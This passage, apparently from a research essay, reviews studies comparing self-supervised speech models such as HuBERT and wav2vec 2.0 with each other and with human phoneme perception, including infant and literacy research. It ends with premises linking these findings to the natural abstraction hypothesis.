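Researchers can run the same recordings through two networks and measure whether the vectors are arranged alike, without using any phoneme labels. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, used a score called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

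Each row of *X* is one network's vector for a frame, and the same row of *Y* is the other network's vector for that frame, with each column's average subtracted in both matrices. The score is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and rescaling, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Chung and colleagues trained nine networks on 960 hours of English audiobooks. Some networks predicted the next stretch of sound, some filled in hidden stretches, and some picked the true continuation from several candidates. Networks trained on the same task were always more alike than networks trained on different tasks, whether they were recurrent, convolutional or transformer.

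Even the choice of distractors in the line-up affected similarity more than the architecture did. A linear classifier misidentified the speaker 41% of the time when the distractors came from the same utterance, as in wav2vec 2.0, but only 9% of the time when some also came from other speakers' recordings. The phone error rates were close, at 33% and 35%. So drawing distractors only from the same utterance removed much of the speaker information from the network's vectors but had little effect on the phone information.

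*Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury, 2024) used several measures to compare HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, each in two sizes, on more than 700,000 frames from TIMIT. It found pairs of individual dimensions, or "neurons", that rose and fell together in neighbouring layers of the same network, but rarely in different networks. However, weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer of one network predicted the individual neurons of another well. The paper concludes that the models share similar subspaces but not individual neurons. The final layers were an exception, differing sharply between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

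A shared subspace need not contain phonemes. If two networks both keep most of the detail in a recording, a weighted sum can probably convert one network's vectors into the other's, even if neither has learned any categories.

Neither study compared its trained networks with untrained ones, and that comparison can change the interpretation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the CKA between language models was 0.864 when their weights were random and 0.612 after training, so training had made them less alike. Networks with similar architectures transform their inputs in similar ways even before they learn anything. The numbers may differ for speech, but a high similarity between two trained speech models is hard to interpret without knowing their similarity before training.

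### Training task or refined targets

El Kheir and colleagues attributed the difference between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to their training tasks, but HuBERT also refines its targets in a second round, which wav2vec 2.0 does not. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the two possible causes by building a hybrid with HuBERT's architecture and fixed cluster labels. The hybrid picks the right label from 101 candidates, as in wav2vec 2.0, instead of comparing all the labels.

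They trained the standard HuBERT and the hybrid for two rounds of 250,000 steps each, on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. They then used canonical correlation analysis to measure how closely each layer's vectors correlate with the identity of the phoneme, the word and the speaker. The results depended on the round and hardly at all on the task:

| Correlation with | After one round | After two rounds |
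| --- | --- | --- |
| Phonemes | Falls sharply after layer 9 | Stays high after layer 9 |
| Words | Peaks at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 | Peaks at about 0.66 in layer 9 |
| Speakers | Highest in the final layers | Drops in the final layers |

Longer training does not explain the change. Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 steps, as many as the two rounds combined, and it behaved like the first-round networks. They argue that the last layers have to produce whatever the targets contain. The first targets describe short stretches of sound, so the last layers return to acoustic detail. The refined targets come from a middle layer that has already lost some of this detail.

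The two second-round networks are similar partly because both learned the same 500 labels, taken from the first-round HuBERT. The wav2vec 2.0 result is more independent, since that network learned its own targets. Huo and Dunbar compared each network with linguistic labels, not with the other networks. Their result is therefore compatible with Chung and colleagues' finding that the task strongly affects similarity, because two networks can encode phonemes equally well and differ in much else.

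Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, compared models by how their vectors change from layer to layer. One measure was curvature, which is how sharply the path from one frame's vector to the next turns. The curvature profiles of HuBERT, WavLM and a related model, UniSpeech, correlated at more than 0.96. Wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec departed from this pattern in their late layers. These two have different training tasks, but the targets of both change during training, while HuBERT and WavLM predict fixed labels. The grouping fits the view that the source of the targets matters. However, similar profiles are only indirect evidence that models agree, because two networks can have identical profiles and still group sounds differently.

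Model size also had a larger effect than the amount of data. The base WavLM had similar profiles whether it was trained on 960 or 94,000 hours of speech, but the large WavLM's profiles were quite different.

Refinement could be seen as support for natural abstractions. Each new network learns from the previous network's summary of speech, and phonemes and words survive better than the speaker's voice. If this led to the same result from any starting point, it would be good evidence for convergence. Huo and Dunbar caution that the process starts from MFCCs, which engineers designed to separate speech sounds from the speaker, and that each training recording contains only one voice, so the network never compares speakers directly. The process also had not settled after two rounds, since a third left the correlation with phonemes about the same but raised the correlation with words and lowered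 the one with speakers. A stronger test would start from labels that favour the speaker and check whether later rounds still lead to phonemes.

### Six networks trained on Dutch

The six Dutch networks of de Heer Kloots and colleagues are a test of whether refinement has the same effect in another language and whether a different random initialization changes the outcome. Of the 831 hours of training speech, 537 come from a corpus of conversations, interviews, news and read speech, 211 from audiobooks and 83 from short sentences read aloud. The two first-round HuBERTs trained for 100,000 steps, while the two second-round HuBERTs and the two wav2vec 2.0 networks trained for 200,000. For comparison, the study also used a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 900 hours of environmental sound.

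The researchers tested each network on Dutch audiobooks read by one man, after every 1,000 steps up to 100,000. They looked for nine kinds of structure:

| Structure | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Acoustics | Do distances between vectors match distances between MFCCs? |
| Phones | Do examples of 37 phones form separate clusters? |
| Syllable types | The same for 20 patterns of consonants and vowels |
| Syllable forms | The same for 100 syllables |
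| Word forms | The same for 250 words |
| Word meaning | Do distances match those between word vectors learned from text? |
| Homophones | Are words that sound alike but differ in spelling kept apart? |
| Part of speech | Do nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs form clusters? |
| Sentence structure | Can a probe recover the grammatical links between words? |

For the five clustering tests, the score for each example is

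$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to other examples of its own category and *b* its average distance to the nearest other category. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. The researchers first used the labels to find the directions that best separate the categories. The scores therefore measure how well a linear formula can pull categories apart, which is closer to a probe than to the clusters k-means would find.

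All nine kinds of structure were generally clearer in the networks trained on speech than in the one trained on other sounds. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic information peaked in the earliest layers, followed by phones and syllables, while most information about words and sentences was concentrated in layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, information about phones, syllables and word forms stayed strong up to the last layers, while information about part of speech and sentence structure peaked earlier and then faded.

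The second-round networks also scored higher than the first-round ones on everything except acoustics. Their training targets came from the first-round network's sixth layer, which was no better than the non-speech network at separating parts of speech or recovering sentence structure. The second-round networks therefore learned more about grammar than their targets directly provided.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the order of learning by fitting an S-shaped curve to each score and marking when it reached 95% of its maximum. Wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT learned acoustics first, then phones, syllables and words at roughly the same time, and finally part of speech and sentence structure. One wav2vec 2.0 network overtook the non-speech network on most linguistic tests after about 10,000 steps, but needed about 25,000 for part of speech and 50,000 for sentence structure. In second-round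 HuBERT, the curves rose closer together, and the first to reach their maximum were phones and syllables, which were also the structures best represented in the layer that supplied its targets.

First-round HuBERT learned in much the same order as wav2vec 2.0, even though it predicts category labels like second-round HuBERT. The effect of refinement therefore appears in Dutch as well as English, and during training as well as in the final layers.

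The two networks in each pair, trained from different random starts, had very similar layer profiles and learned in a similar order. Two second-round HuBERTs trained further as speech recognisers got 26% and 25% of words wrong on a Dutch benchmark, and the two wav2vec 2.0 networks both got 32% wrong. But similar scores don't show that two networks divide speech in the same way. They could separate [p] from [b] equally well and still arrange the variants of /p/ differently.

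The shared order of learning is also weak evidence for shared categories. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise found that phonemes emerge before words and words before syntax. Sentence structure depends on longer stretches of speech than phones do, so almost any network that learned short patterns before long ones would produce this order.

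Training from 100,000 to 200,000 steps changed little, and only the score for sentence structure improved consistently. One second-round HuBERT became unstable, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. Since the phone score had already levelled off, much longer training on the same targets would probably not bring these networks much closer to phonemes.

### The language a model hears

The networks in the Dutch study were all trained on the same language. A year earlier, *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) compared four wav2vec 2.0 networks with the same architecture but different training audio. One was trained on 831 hours of Dutch, one on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament speech in 23 languages (including 4,500 hours of Dutch), and one on 600 hours of environmental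 sound.

The output of the convolutional layers was about equally informative in all four networks, and the Dutch network's advantage appeared only in the transformer layers. Its advantage on phones was small overall, perhaps because Dutch shares many sounds with English, but was clearer for sounds that English lacks, such as the vowel of *huis* ("house").

The Dutch network's advantage looks larger on some measures than on others. It was clear with trained probes and with clustering along directions chosen using the phone labels, but not in an ABX test of 59 Dutch contrasts across different speakers and contexts. The researchers suggest that the information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the representation space, so a probe can find it but it barely affects overall distances. If so, a comparison based on distances would make networks trained on different languages look more alike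 than probes would.

The differences were larger after the researchers trained each network further on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch. The table shows the percentage of words each one got wrong:

| Original training | Read speech | Conversation | News and telephone speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | 10.4 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| 23 languages | 12.7 | 78.8 | 37.2 |
| English | 21.5 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
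| Environmental sound | 43.5 | 94.9 | 75.7 |

English training provides about two thirds of the improvement that Dutch training brings over training on environmental sound when the networks are tested on read speech, but only about a third on conversation. These results suggest that much of what a network learns from one language is useful for another, though a substantial part is not. The fractions don't measure how much speech knowledge is universal, because the English network was trained only on audiobooks, while the Dutch one was also trained on conversations.

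Gubian and colleagues studied networks trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. How cleanly the networks separated tones from phones geometrically depended more on the test language than on the training language. All the networks separated them most cleanly in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, which was not in any network's training data. Tones and phones are also most independent of each other in Mandarin and least independent in Thai, with Vietnamese in between. Networks trained on different languages thus organised the same recordings in similar ways, apparently because they responded to regularities in the recordings.

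Models trained on the same language can also behave differently. In Choi and colleagues' vector arithmetic tests, HuBERT did much worse on unfamiliar languages than on English, while WavLM did equally well on both.

Languages can also require conflicting categories. French /p/ has no puff of breath, so it resembles an English /b/ at the start of a word. A network trained on both languages has to represent these sounds separately or use one representation for different phonemes. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) studied this with HuBERTs trained on English, French or both, repeating the full training three times for each condition.

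| Training speech | ABX error for phones (%) | Real words preferred to invented ones (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours of one language | 10.8 | 58.5 |
| 500 hours of one language | 11.2 | 56.5 |
| 500 hours of each language | 11.6 | 52.1 |
| The same, with a language classifier | 10.4 | 55.2 |
| The same, with separate targets for each language | 11.2 | 56.7 |

The second column shows how often a language model trained on the network's units scored a real word higher than an invented one, so chance is 50%. The bilingual network did worse than networks trained on only 500 hours of a single language, so less speech per language does not explain its disadvantage. Bilingual training on 1,000 hours of each language did not close the gap either.

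A linear probe identified the language of the bilingual network's input with less than 1% error, but English and French sounds were thoroughly mixed in the network's vectors, with a sound's neighbours about as likely to come from the other language as from its own. De Seyssel and colleagues then trained the first-round network to identify the language as well. In another version, they gave English and French separate sets of cluster labels for the second round. Both changes improved word scores and left the two languages mostly mixed. The most useful arrangement seems to be sharing sounds between languages while marking each sound's language.

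The phone scores are less conclusive. The bilingual network's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across repeated runs, slightly more than its 0.8-point gap from the 1,000-hour networks. Training the classifier on shuffled language labels, as a control, also reduced the phone error, to 11.1%, but did not improve the word score.

The order in which a network is trained on languages also affects how well it learns them. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports that training on another language first made networks worse at the language they learned next. Starting with French usually did less harm than starting with Japanese. If networks reached the same categories regardless of their training history, their first language should make no lasting difference.

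### Separating the sources of agreement

Networks may agree because they receive the same sound, because they share an architecture, or because they have learned from speech. Each control leaves different explanations for any remaining agreement:

| A speech-trained network agrees with | Possible causes |
| --- | --- |
| A spectrogram or MFCCs | The sound itself |
| An untrained network of the same design | The sound and the architecture |
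| The same design trained on other sounds | The sound, the architecture and general experience of predicting sound |
| The same design trained on another language | All of these, plus what the languages have in common |
| A different architecture trained on the same speech | The sound, the speech and anything else the training procedures share |

Chung and colleagues found that every network's vectors differed strongly from the mel spectrogram, so the networks did more than copy their input. In a Dutch study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used a non-speech network to show that experience of speech adds further structure. Martin and colleagues showed the same for English stops, using untrained and non-speech HuBERTs. But the Dutch study's only non-speech network is a wav2vec 2.0, so the study has no matching control for HuBERT's task.

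To change the architecture alone, Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, replaced HuBERT's transformer layers with Mamba, a design that reads the frames in sequence and carries a running summary forward:

$$h_t=\bar{A}\,h_{t-1}+\bar{B}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

Here *x* is the input at frame *t*, *h* is the summary and *y* is the output. The input determines how much the network adds to the summary and how much of the existing summary it keeps. A transformer instead uses all the frames directly. The version of Mamba closest to the standard HuBERT processes each recording in both directions.

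With 100 clusters, the Mamba version's best phone purity was slightly higher than the transformer's. Its correlation with phones started lower, rose more steeply through the layers, and peaked at a similar level. But a probe for recognising phonemes made more errors with Mamba (10.7%) than with the transformer (7.5%). In smaller networks, Mamba had the lower error rate, at 11.4% against the transformer's 12.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

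Transformers are therefore not necessary for units that resemble phonemes. Still, the Mamba networks kept HuBERT's convolutional layers, its masking, its first labels from MFCCs and its training audiobooks. The recurrent and convolutional networks of Chung and colleagues shared a human-designed input, the mel spectrogram. All these networks learn by predicting recorded sound. The missing comparison is with a very different learner, perhaps one that receives raw sound without a mel scale and learns speech by acting on what people tell it. If its categories matched HuBERT's, a shared design or prediction task could not easily explain the match.

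Another gap would be much cheaper to fill. In DiscoPhon, Poli and colleagues scored the units of HuBERT and SpidR against the same phoneme inventories but not against each other. Researchers could label the same recordings with both models and compute

$$I(U;V\mid P)$$

the information that one model's units give about the other's when the phoneme is already known. A value near zero would mean that the models agree only on phonemes. A high value would mean that they also divide phonemes in similar ways, and adding the neighbouring sounds to *P* would show how much of that is due to context. Two clusterings of a single model would give a realistic upper limit, since k-means can produce different units from the same vectors.

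## Whether phonemes are the categories that human listeners use

Researchers who score a model's units against phonemes treat phonemes as the human standard. But listeners may recognise words using some other unit, in which case a model's units could match phonemes poorly and still divide speech much as people do. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether listeners use phonemes. Kazanina, Bowers and Idsardi (2017), in *Phonemes*, defend the phoneme as a unit of speech perception and say theirs is now the minority view.

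### Infants, "rock" and "lock"

At six to eight months, infants learning English and infants learning Japanese are about equally good at telling [r] from [l], the first sounds of "rock" and "lock". By ten to twelve months, the English learners are better at it. The usual explanation is that infants have by then learned the phonetic categories of their language, units about as long as a vowel or a consonant, and use them to perceive all speech. Japanese has one consonant where English has these two, so a Japanese learner would put both sounds in the same category.

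Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, reproduced the difference with a learner that has no such categories. It is a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical clustering method and not a neural network. Like the mixtures that Choi and colleagues fitted to single phonemes, it consists of bell-shaped clusters, but the program fits them to all the speech at once and infers from the data how many it needs. Its input is the same kind of MFCC summary as for HuBERT's first labels, computed every 10 milliseconds. For each frame *x*, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each cluster *k*:

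$$p_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

where 𝒩 and π are again a cluster's curve and weight.

Schatz and colleagues trained separate models on read English, read Japanese, spontaneous English and spontaneous Japanese. The read collections had about 19.5 hours of speech each and the spontaneous ones about nine. All the speakers were adults, because no recordings from infants' homes were clear enough. In ABX tests, the models trained on Japanese made many more errors than the English ones at telling [r] from [l], but not at telling apart the first sounds of "wet" and "yet". One hour of training speech was enough to produce the [r]–[l] gap, and more speech widened it. Across both languages, 81.7% of the 1,295 contrasts were easier for the model trained on the matching language.

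The researchers then checked whether the clusters behaved like phonetic categories:

| Test | A phonetic category | The learned units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of units | About as many as the language has phonemes | More than ten times as many |
| Average duration | About 92 milliseconds | About a quarter of that |
| Units for the middle sound of a word, said ten times by one person | One | About two |
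| The same, said once each by ten people | One | About three |

The repetition tests were lenient. If the unit at the midpoint differed from the others, the program could substitute any unit active within 46 milliseconds on either side. A phoneme recogniser trained on transcripts passed, so the recordings did not cause the failures.

The units are so short partly because the mixture model treats each frame as a separate draw, as k-means does, so nothing in it favors keeping the same unit from one frame to the next. The tests therefore leave open whether other statistical learners could produce units the length of a phone. But they show that a learner can develop the infants' difference between [r] and [l] without such units, which weakens the main argument for attributing phonetic categories to infants. The match with infants is only qualitative and rests mainly on this one contrast.

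### Three effects with different timetables

If infants haven't learned categories by their first birthday, something else must have changed. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, propose that infants first learn a perceptual space, meaning how different any two sounds seem. They learn to divide that space into categories later, or more gradually. Feldman and colleagues base their case on three effects that psychologists usually attribute to category knowledge:

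| Effect | First year | Later childhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp boundary: labels switch abruptly along a series of sounds | Very shallow boundaries in the few studies that tested infants | Boundaries steepen between ages 3 and 7, sometimes later |
| Discrimination peak: listeners tell neighbouring sounds apart best near the boundary | Mixed evidence | Peaks sharpen along with the boundaries |
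| Uneven sensitivity: listeners are better at some differences than at others, depending on their language | Large changes, by 6–8 months for vowels and 10–12 months for consonants | Continues into adulthood |

Sensitivity to foreign contrasts falls years before the boundaries become steep, whereas all three effects should develop together if categories caused them. Young children may be bad at labelling tasks, but that can't explain the whole delay, because the boundaries steepen at different rates for different sounds and acoustic cues.

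The discrimination peak is harder to interpret. English-learning infants already have one for voicing at one month, but some nonhuman animals have the same peak, so it may come from the auditory system rather than from knowledge of categories. A meta-analysis of English learners found no sign that the peak sharpens during the first year. However, one study of French learners found a change between four and eight months in the direction category learning would predict.

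Some infant experiments do seem to require categories. In the conditioned head-turn procedure, an infant hears a repeating sound and learns that turning towards the loudspeaker when the sound changes makes toys light up. Infants trained on a contrast in one voice then respond correctly to new voices. However, at first they also turn when the voice or pitch changes, and they do this less as the session goes on, so they may be learning the category in the laboratory from the reward.

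Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence yet that infants learn a perceptual space. The closest evidence comes from adults who heard artificial sounds in which two properties always varied together. Afterwards, they could still distinguish sounds that fitted this correlation but not sounds that broke it.

The dispute about infants is also about phonetic categories, which are less abstract than phonemes. A phonetic category in this literature is roughly an allophone, so an infant with separate categories for [pʰ] and [p] would count as having learned phonetic categories even without a phoneme /p/ that covers both. Feldman and colleagues cite wav2vec 2.0 among the algorithms that learn a perceptual space. If their account is right, a network that separates sounds well but lacks units for phonemes resembles a one-year-old in that respect. Whether it also differs from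 adults depends on whether adults use phonemes.

### Whether adults recognise words through phonemes

Adults have sharp boundaries between sounds such as [b] and [p], but these could be boundaries between phones rather than phonemes. Researchers dispute whether listeners match speech to words using units that are the size of a single sound and the same wherever they occur in a word, so that "book" and "tab" contain the same /b/.

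Port (2007), in *How are words stored in memory?*, rejects this, arguing that people store words in a detailed auditory code that includes the speaker's voice, and work out abstract descriptions only when they need them. Experiments support such theories by showing that people often recognise a degraded word more easily if they heard it earlier in the same voice. Kazanina and colleagues reply that this advantage disappears in elderly people, in patients with amnesia and, under some conditions, in younger people when the word is clear. They attribute the advantage to memory for particular events, which may be separate from the system that recognises words.

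They also list experiments in which listeners seem to use units smaller than a syllable:

- People heard a continuous stream of invented words such as "puragi" and "poregi", built on the consonants *p-r-g*. They later picked out the words from fragments that crossed word boundaries. Syllables followed one another with the same probabilities within words as between them, so the listeners must have tracked the consonants.
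- People who heard "banket" in one ear and "lanket" in the other sometimes reported "blanket". If syllables were the smallest units, it would be hard to explain how an [l] could move into the middle of one.
- People who heard "bus" looked at a picture for "sub" more than at one for "sun", although "sun" has its [s] and vowel in the same order as "sub".

The first two results support units the size of a phone, but these could be allophones, which depend on position, rather than phonemes. The result for "bus" and "sub" is better evidence for phonemes, because [b] and [s] swap positions between the two words. In recordings of brain activity, the response to [da] and [ta] within about 200 milliseconds depended on whether the listener's language treats the two consonants as separate phonemes, as Russian does, or as variants of one, as Korean does.

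Kazanina and colleagues consider the evidence from language structure even stronger. "Stamping" divides into the syllables "stam" and "ping", so a listener who stored words as whole syllables would not find "stamp" in it. "Solid" has a full vowel after the [s], while "solidity" has a weak one, so a listener who stored words as phones would not find "solid" in "solidity". In Hebrew, the root *k-t-b* ("write") can begin with [k], [x] or [g], depending on the surrounding sounds, and its other consonants vary too. An acoustic pattern loose enough to cover every version would also fit *g-d-p*, the root for "scorn".

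These examples are good evidence that people's knowledge of how words are related involves something like phonemes. They are weaker evidence that listeners use phonemes to recognise words, because a listener could recognise "solidity" from stored phones or syllables and connect it with "solid" afterwards. Kazanina and colleagues object that models of this kind don't explain how a listener would discover that [tʰ] and [t] belong together.

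### The dispute over selective adaptation

Selective adaptation is a more direct test. Someone who hears many words with a clear [b] becomes less likely to hear an ambiguous sound as /b/. If listeners use one /b/ for all positions, hearing words that end in [b] should change how they hear a [b] at the start of a word. *Spoken word identification involves accessing position invariant phoneme representations* (Bowers, Kazanina and Andermane, 2016) reported this result. Listeners heard an ambiguous blend of "bump" and "dump" as "dump" more often after words with /b/ than after words with /d/, whether the words began with the sound, like "blue", or ended with it, like "club".

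Mitterer, Reinisch and McQueen (2018), in *Allophones not phonemes in spoken word recognition*, responded with experiments that favoured allophones, finding adaptation only when the repeated words and the test sound shared one. Samuel (2020), in *Psycholinguists should resist the allure of linguistic units as perceptual units*, presented results showing that the 2016 effect was an artefact, but he did not side with allophones. He read half a century of such studies as showing that listeners will use almost any pattern they have heard often enough, whether or not linguists have a name for it.

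Other learning experiments also favour allophones. Listeners who learned to hear an odd sound at the end of a syllable as /r/ or /l/ did not carry this over to the start of a syllable. Kazanina and colleagues reply that someone who gets used to an ornate capital "A" likewise has no reason to read a small "a" differently, even if both lead to the same abstract letter. This reply is fair, but it makes phonemes hard to test, since they no longer predict that learning spreads between allophones. Kazanina and colleagues answer that no theory has ever proposed phonemes as the only units below the word, so evidence for other units can't rule phonemes out.

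If Samuel is right, there may be no single human inventory to compare with a model's units. People would rely on phones, syllables and common sequences together, so scoring a network with hundreds of units of different sizes against forty phonemes would understate its similarity to human listeners.

Adult perception is also less categorical than the sharp boundaries imply. In an eye-tracking experiment, people heard "bear" with the start of voicing delayed by different amounts, always within the range for /b/. The closer the sound came to /p/, the more they looked at a picture of a pear, so they had kept information about differences within the category. On the "ball" and "mall" test, most standard speech models fell roughly halfway between gradual and abrupt. Without listeners' scores on the same series, this result doesn't show that the models differ from people.

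### What learning an alphabet does

Most of the adults in these experiments could read an alphabet, and an alphabet teaches people to think of words as strings of separate sounds. *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* (Morais, Cary and colleagues, 1979) tested 30 illiterate adults in a poor farming area of Portugal and 30 adults from the same area who had learned to read at 15 or later. Half of each group had to remove the first sound from what they heard, for example turning "purso" into "urso" (bear), and the other half had to add one. On invented words, where nobody could guess the answer from vocabulary, the illiterate group got 19% right and the readers 72%. Half of the illiterate participants got all of these items wrong.

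When another group of illiterate people from the same background had to reverse the order of two units, they succeeded 48% of the time with syllables but only 9% of the time with phones, so a general difficulty with such tasks does not explain the result.

Read, Zhang and colleagues (1986), in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing*, separated the effect of knowing an alphabet from that of literacy in general. They repeated the experiment with workers at a university in Beijing, all of whom could read Chinese characters. The 12 who had also learned pinyin, which writes Mandarin in Roman letters, got 83% of the invented syllables right, compared with 21% for the 18 who had not. Those without pinyin were older (49 on average, compared with 33) and had less schooling. The effect of pinyin seems to last, since a cook who could read only half of a short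 list of pinyin words still removed the first sound correctly in 14 of 20 trials.

Both experiments measured conscious awareness. Morais and colleagues stress that people who can't deliberately manipulate phones might still use them unconsciously when they listen. Morais, Castro and colleagues (1987) later tested this by playing a different word to each ear. Kazanina and colleagues report that fusions involving a single sound, like "blanket", made up 52% for literate listeners and 37% for illiterate ones. Illiterate people therefore seem to use phone-sized units too. Reading may still affect perception, since the figure for illiterate listeners was lower, and neither figure shows that the units are abstract enough to be phonemes.

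### More than one phoneme inventory

Even linguists who accept phonemes don't always agree on which phonemes a language has. In a 1934 paper, the linguist Yuen Ren Chao argued that there is usually more than one way to reduce a language's sounds to phonemes. He regarded the alternatives as better or worse for a given purpose, not as correct or incorrect.

A well-known example is the Mandarin consonant [tɕ], written *j* in pinyin, which occurs only before [i], [y] and the corresponding glides, where [k], [ts] and [tʂ] never occur. [tɕ] is therefore in complementary distribution with all three, and a linguist can assign it to any of them or treat it as a separate phoneme. Phonetic similarity doesn't settle the choice, because [tɕ] has something in common with each.

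Definitions of the phoneme also differ. Morais and colleagues note two in a footnote. Traditionally, a phoneme is a class of phones. In generative linguistics, it is an abstract unit that depends on how a word is built, and rules convert it into a pronunciation. The same recording can contain different phonemes under the two definitions. For example, the first vowel of "solidity" would usually count as a weak vowel under the traditional definition, but Kazanina and colleagues analyse it as the full vowel of "solid", reduced by a rule.

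Pronouncing dictionaries normally list the weak vowel, so a network that used one unit for both vowels would lose points for agreeing with the generative analysis. DiscoPhon likewise scores each language against one fixed inventory and would count any rival analysis as errors. Scoring against a single analysis can explain mismatches over particular sounds, such as some Mandarin vowels, but not why HuBERT's labels change several times within a single vowel, since no phonemic analysis divides vowels that way.

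### Comparing models with listeners

Researchers can avoid choosing a phoneme inventory by giving people and models the same recordings and comparing how well each tells the sounds apart. *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?* (Millet and Dunbar, 2022) did this with French-speaking and English-speaking listeners and three models: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and CPC, which learns by predicting upcoming speech. All three models captured fairly fine details of what people perceived. CPC also showed a small effect of its training language, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT did not, and seemed to have learned representations suited to speech in any language. Phone recognisers trained on labels predicted the coarser effects of the listeners' native language better than the self-supervised models did.

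Schatz and colleagues had similarly found that their phoneme recogniser, trained on transcripts, showed a larger difference between English and Japanese than their clustering model did. They compared the recogniser to an adult and the clustering model to an infant. Both results suggest that training with labels brings a model closer to adult perception. But the labels also supply the phoneme categories, so these results don't show that adults learned the categories in the same way.

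Wav2vec 2.0 may appear to lack a native-language effect partly because the results are averaged over many contrasts. In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues did find an overall effect of language when they tested the model on Hindi and English, but the model did not resemble human listeners on finer comparisons. The effect may also be hidden because distances between vectors can miss language-specific information, as they seemed to for Dutch.

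### An ambiguous sound after "t" and "s"

English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". In a classic experiment, listeners tended to hear a sound halfway between [l] and [r] as /r/ after [t] and as /l/ after [s]. de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, repeated the test with wav2vec 2.0. They used two synthetic voices to make series of 11 steps from "lih" to "rih" and put [t], [s] or [v] in front. They then measured how close the network's vector for each sound *X* came to its vectors for the clear [l] and [r] at the two ends:

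$$\mathrm{sim}(X,R)=\frac{D(X,L)}{D(X,L)+D(X,R)}$$

*D* is one minus the cosine similarity, so a value above 0.5 means that the sound is closer to [r].

In a version trained further on transcripts, the preference switched to [r] at step 4 after [t] and at step 6 after [s], the same bias people have. The purely self-supervised version had a weaker bias in the same direction, beginning around the fourth or fifth transformer layer. An untrained network and one trained on environmental sounds had no clear bias. The bias must therefore come from training on speech, and models can learn it without labels.

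This bias doesn't require phonemes either. A network could acquire it by learning that sounds like [r] often follow sounds like [t] and sounds like [l] seldom do, which is a regularity among phones. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema call their experiments exploratory and do not generalise from this one case. Kirby and colleagues, whose test of Mandarin tones with the same measure was negative, point out that even Japanese quail compensate for the influence of neighbouring speech sounds. A model that also compensates would resemble human listeners in this respect, but the resemblance would not necessarily be linguistic.

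### Gaining native contrasts while losing foreign ones

During their first year, infants usually get better at distinguishing native contrasts and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether a network's training task could produce both changes. Yoo trained small transformers of about seven million parameters on English speech to children. One task was to reconstruct hidden frames of a mel spectrogram, and the other was to pick the next frame from several candidates. The table gives the change in first-layer ABX accuracy during training, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs with different random starts.

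| Learner | English contrasts | Mandarin contrasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network reconstructing hidden frames | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Network picking the next frame | +1.9 | +3.5 |
| English-learning infants | Improve | Usually decline |

Neither task reproduces the infants' pattern. The reconstruction network loses more accuracy on Mandarin, but most of this loss does not come from adapting to English. When Yoo trained such networks on read Mandarin, their accuracy on Mandarin contrasts still fell by 4.7 points. Across all the languages he tested, training on the matching language made an average difference of only 2.2 points.

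The kind of speech mattered too. The loss on Mandarin was 3.6 times as large after training on read English as after training on speech to children. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* reports a similar result for CPC, which lost foreign contrasts when trained on clean speech but not when trained on noisy speech to children. Infants, however, lose these contrasts while hearing noisy speech at home.

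Yoo then tried six other training schemes. Some added word labels or word meanings, and others pulled sounds towards learned prototypes. In every case, accuracy on the two languages rose or fell together. He argues that a single task changes a representation that both languages share, and that a learner would need some signal of which contrasts matter in its own language.

These networks are far smaller than the standard speech models, and each was trained on only about 11 hours of speech. The wav2vec 2.0 task also combines elements of Yoo's two tasks, so his results don't predict which way that model would change.

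## The argument from speech models to natural abstractions

The researchers who built and tested these speech models were studying speech, and Wentworth's case for the natural abstraction hypothesis relies on examples such as gases and gears. An argument from the models to the hypothesis needs steps that neither side has supplied. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

1. The models receive no human categories.
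2. What they learn matches categories that people use.
3. The match comes from structure in the recordings, not from biases that people built into the models or share with them.
4. What holds for speech sounds holds for other concepts.

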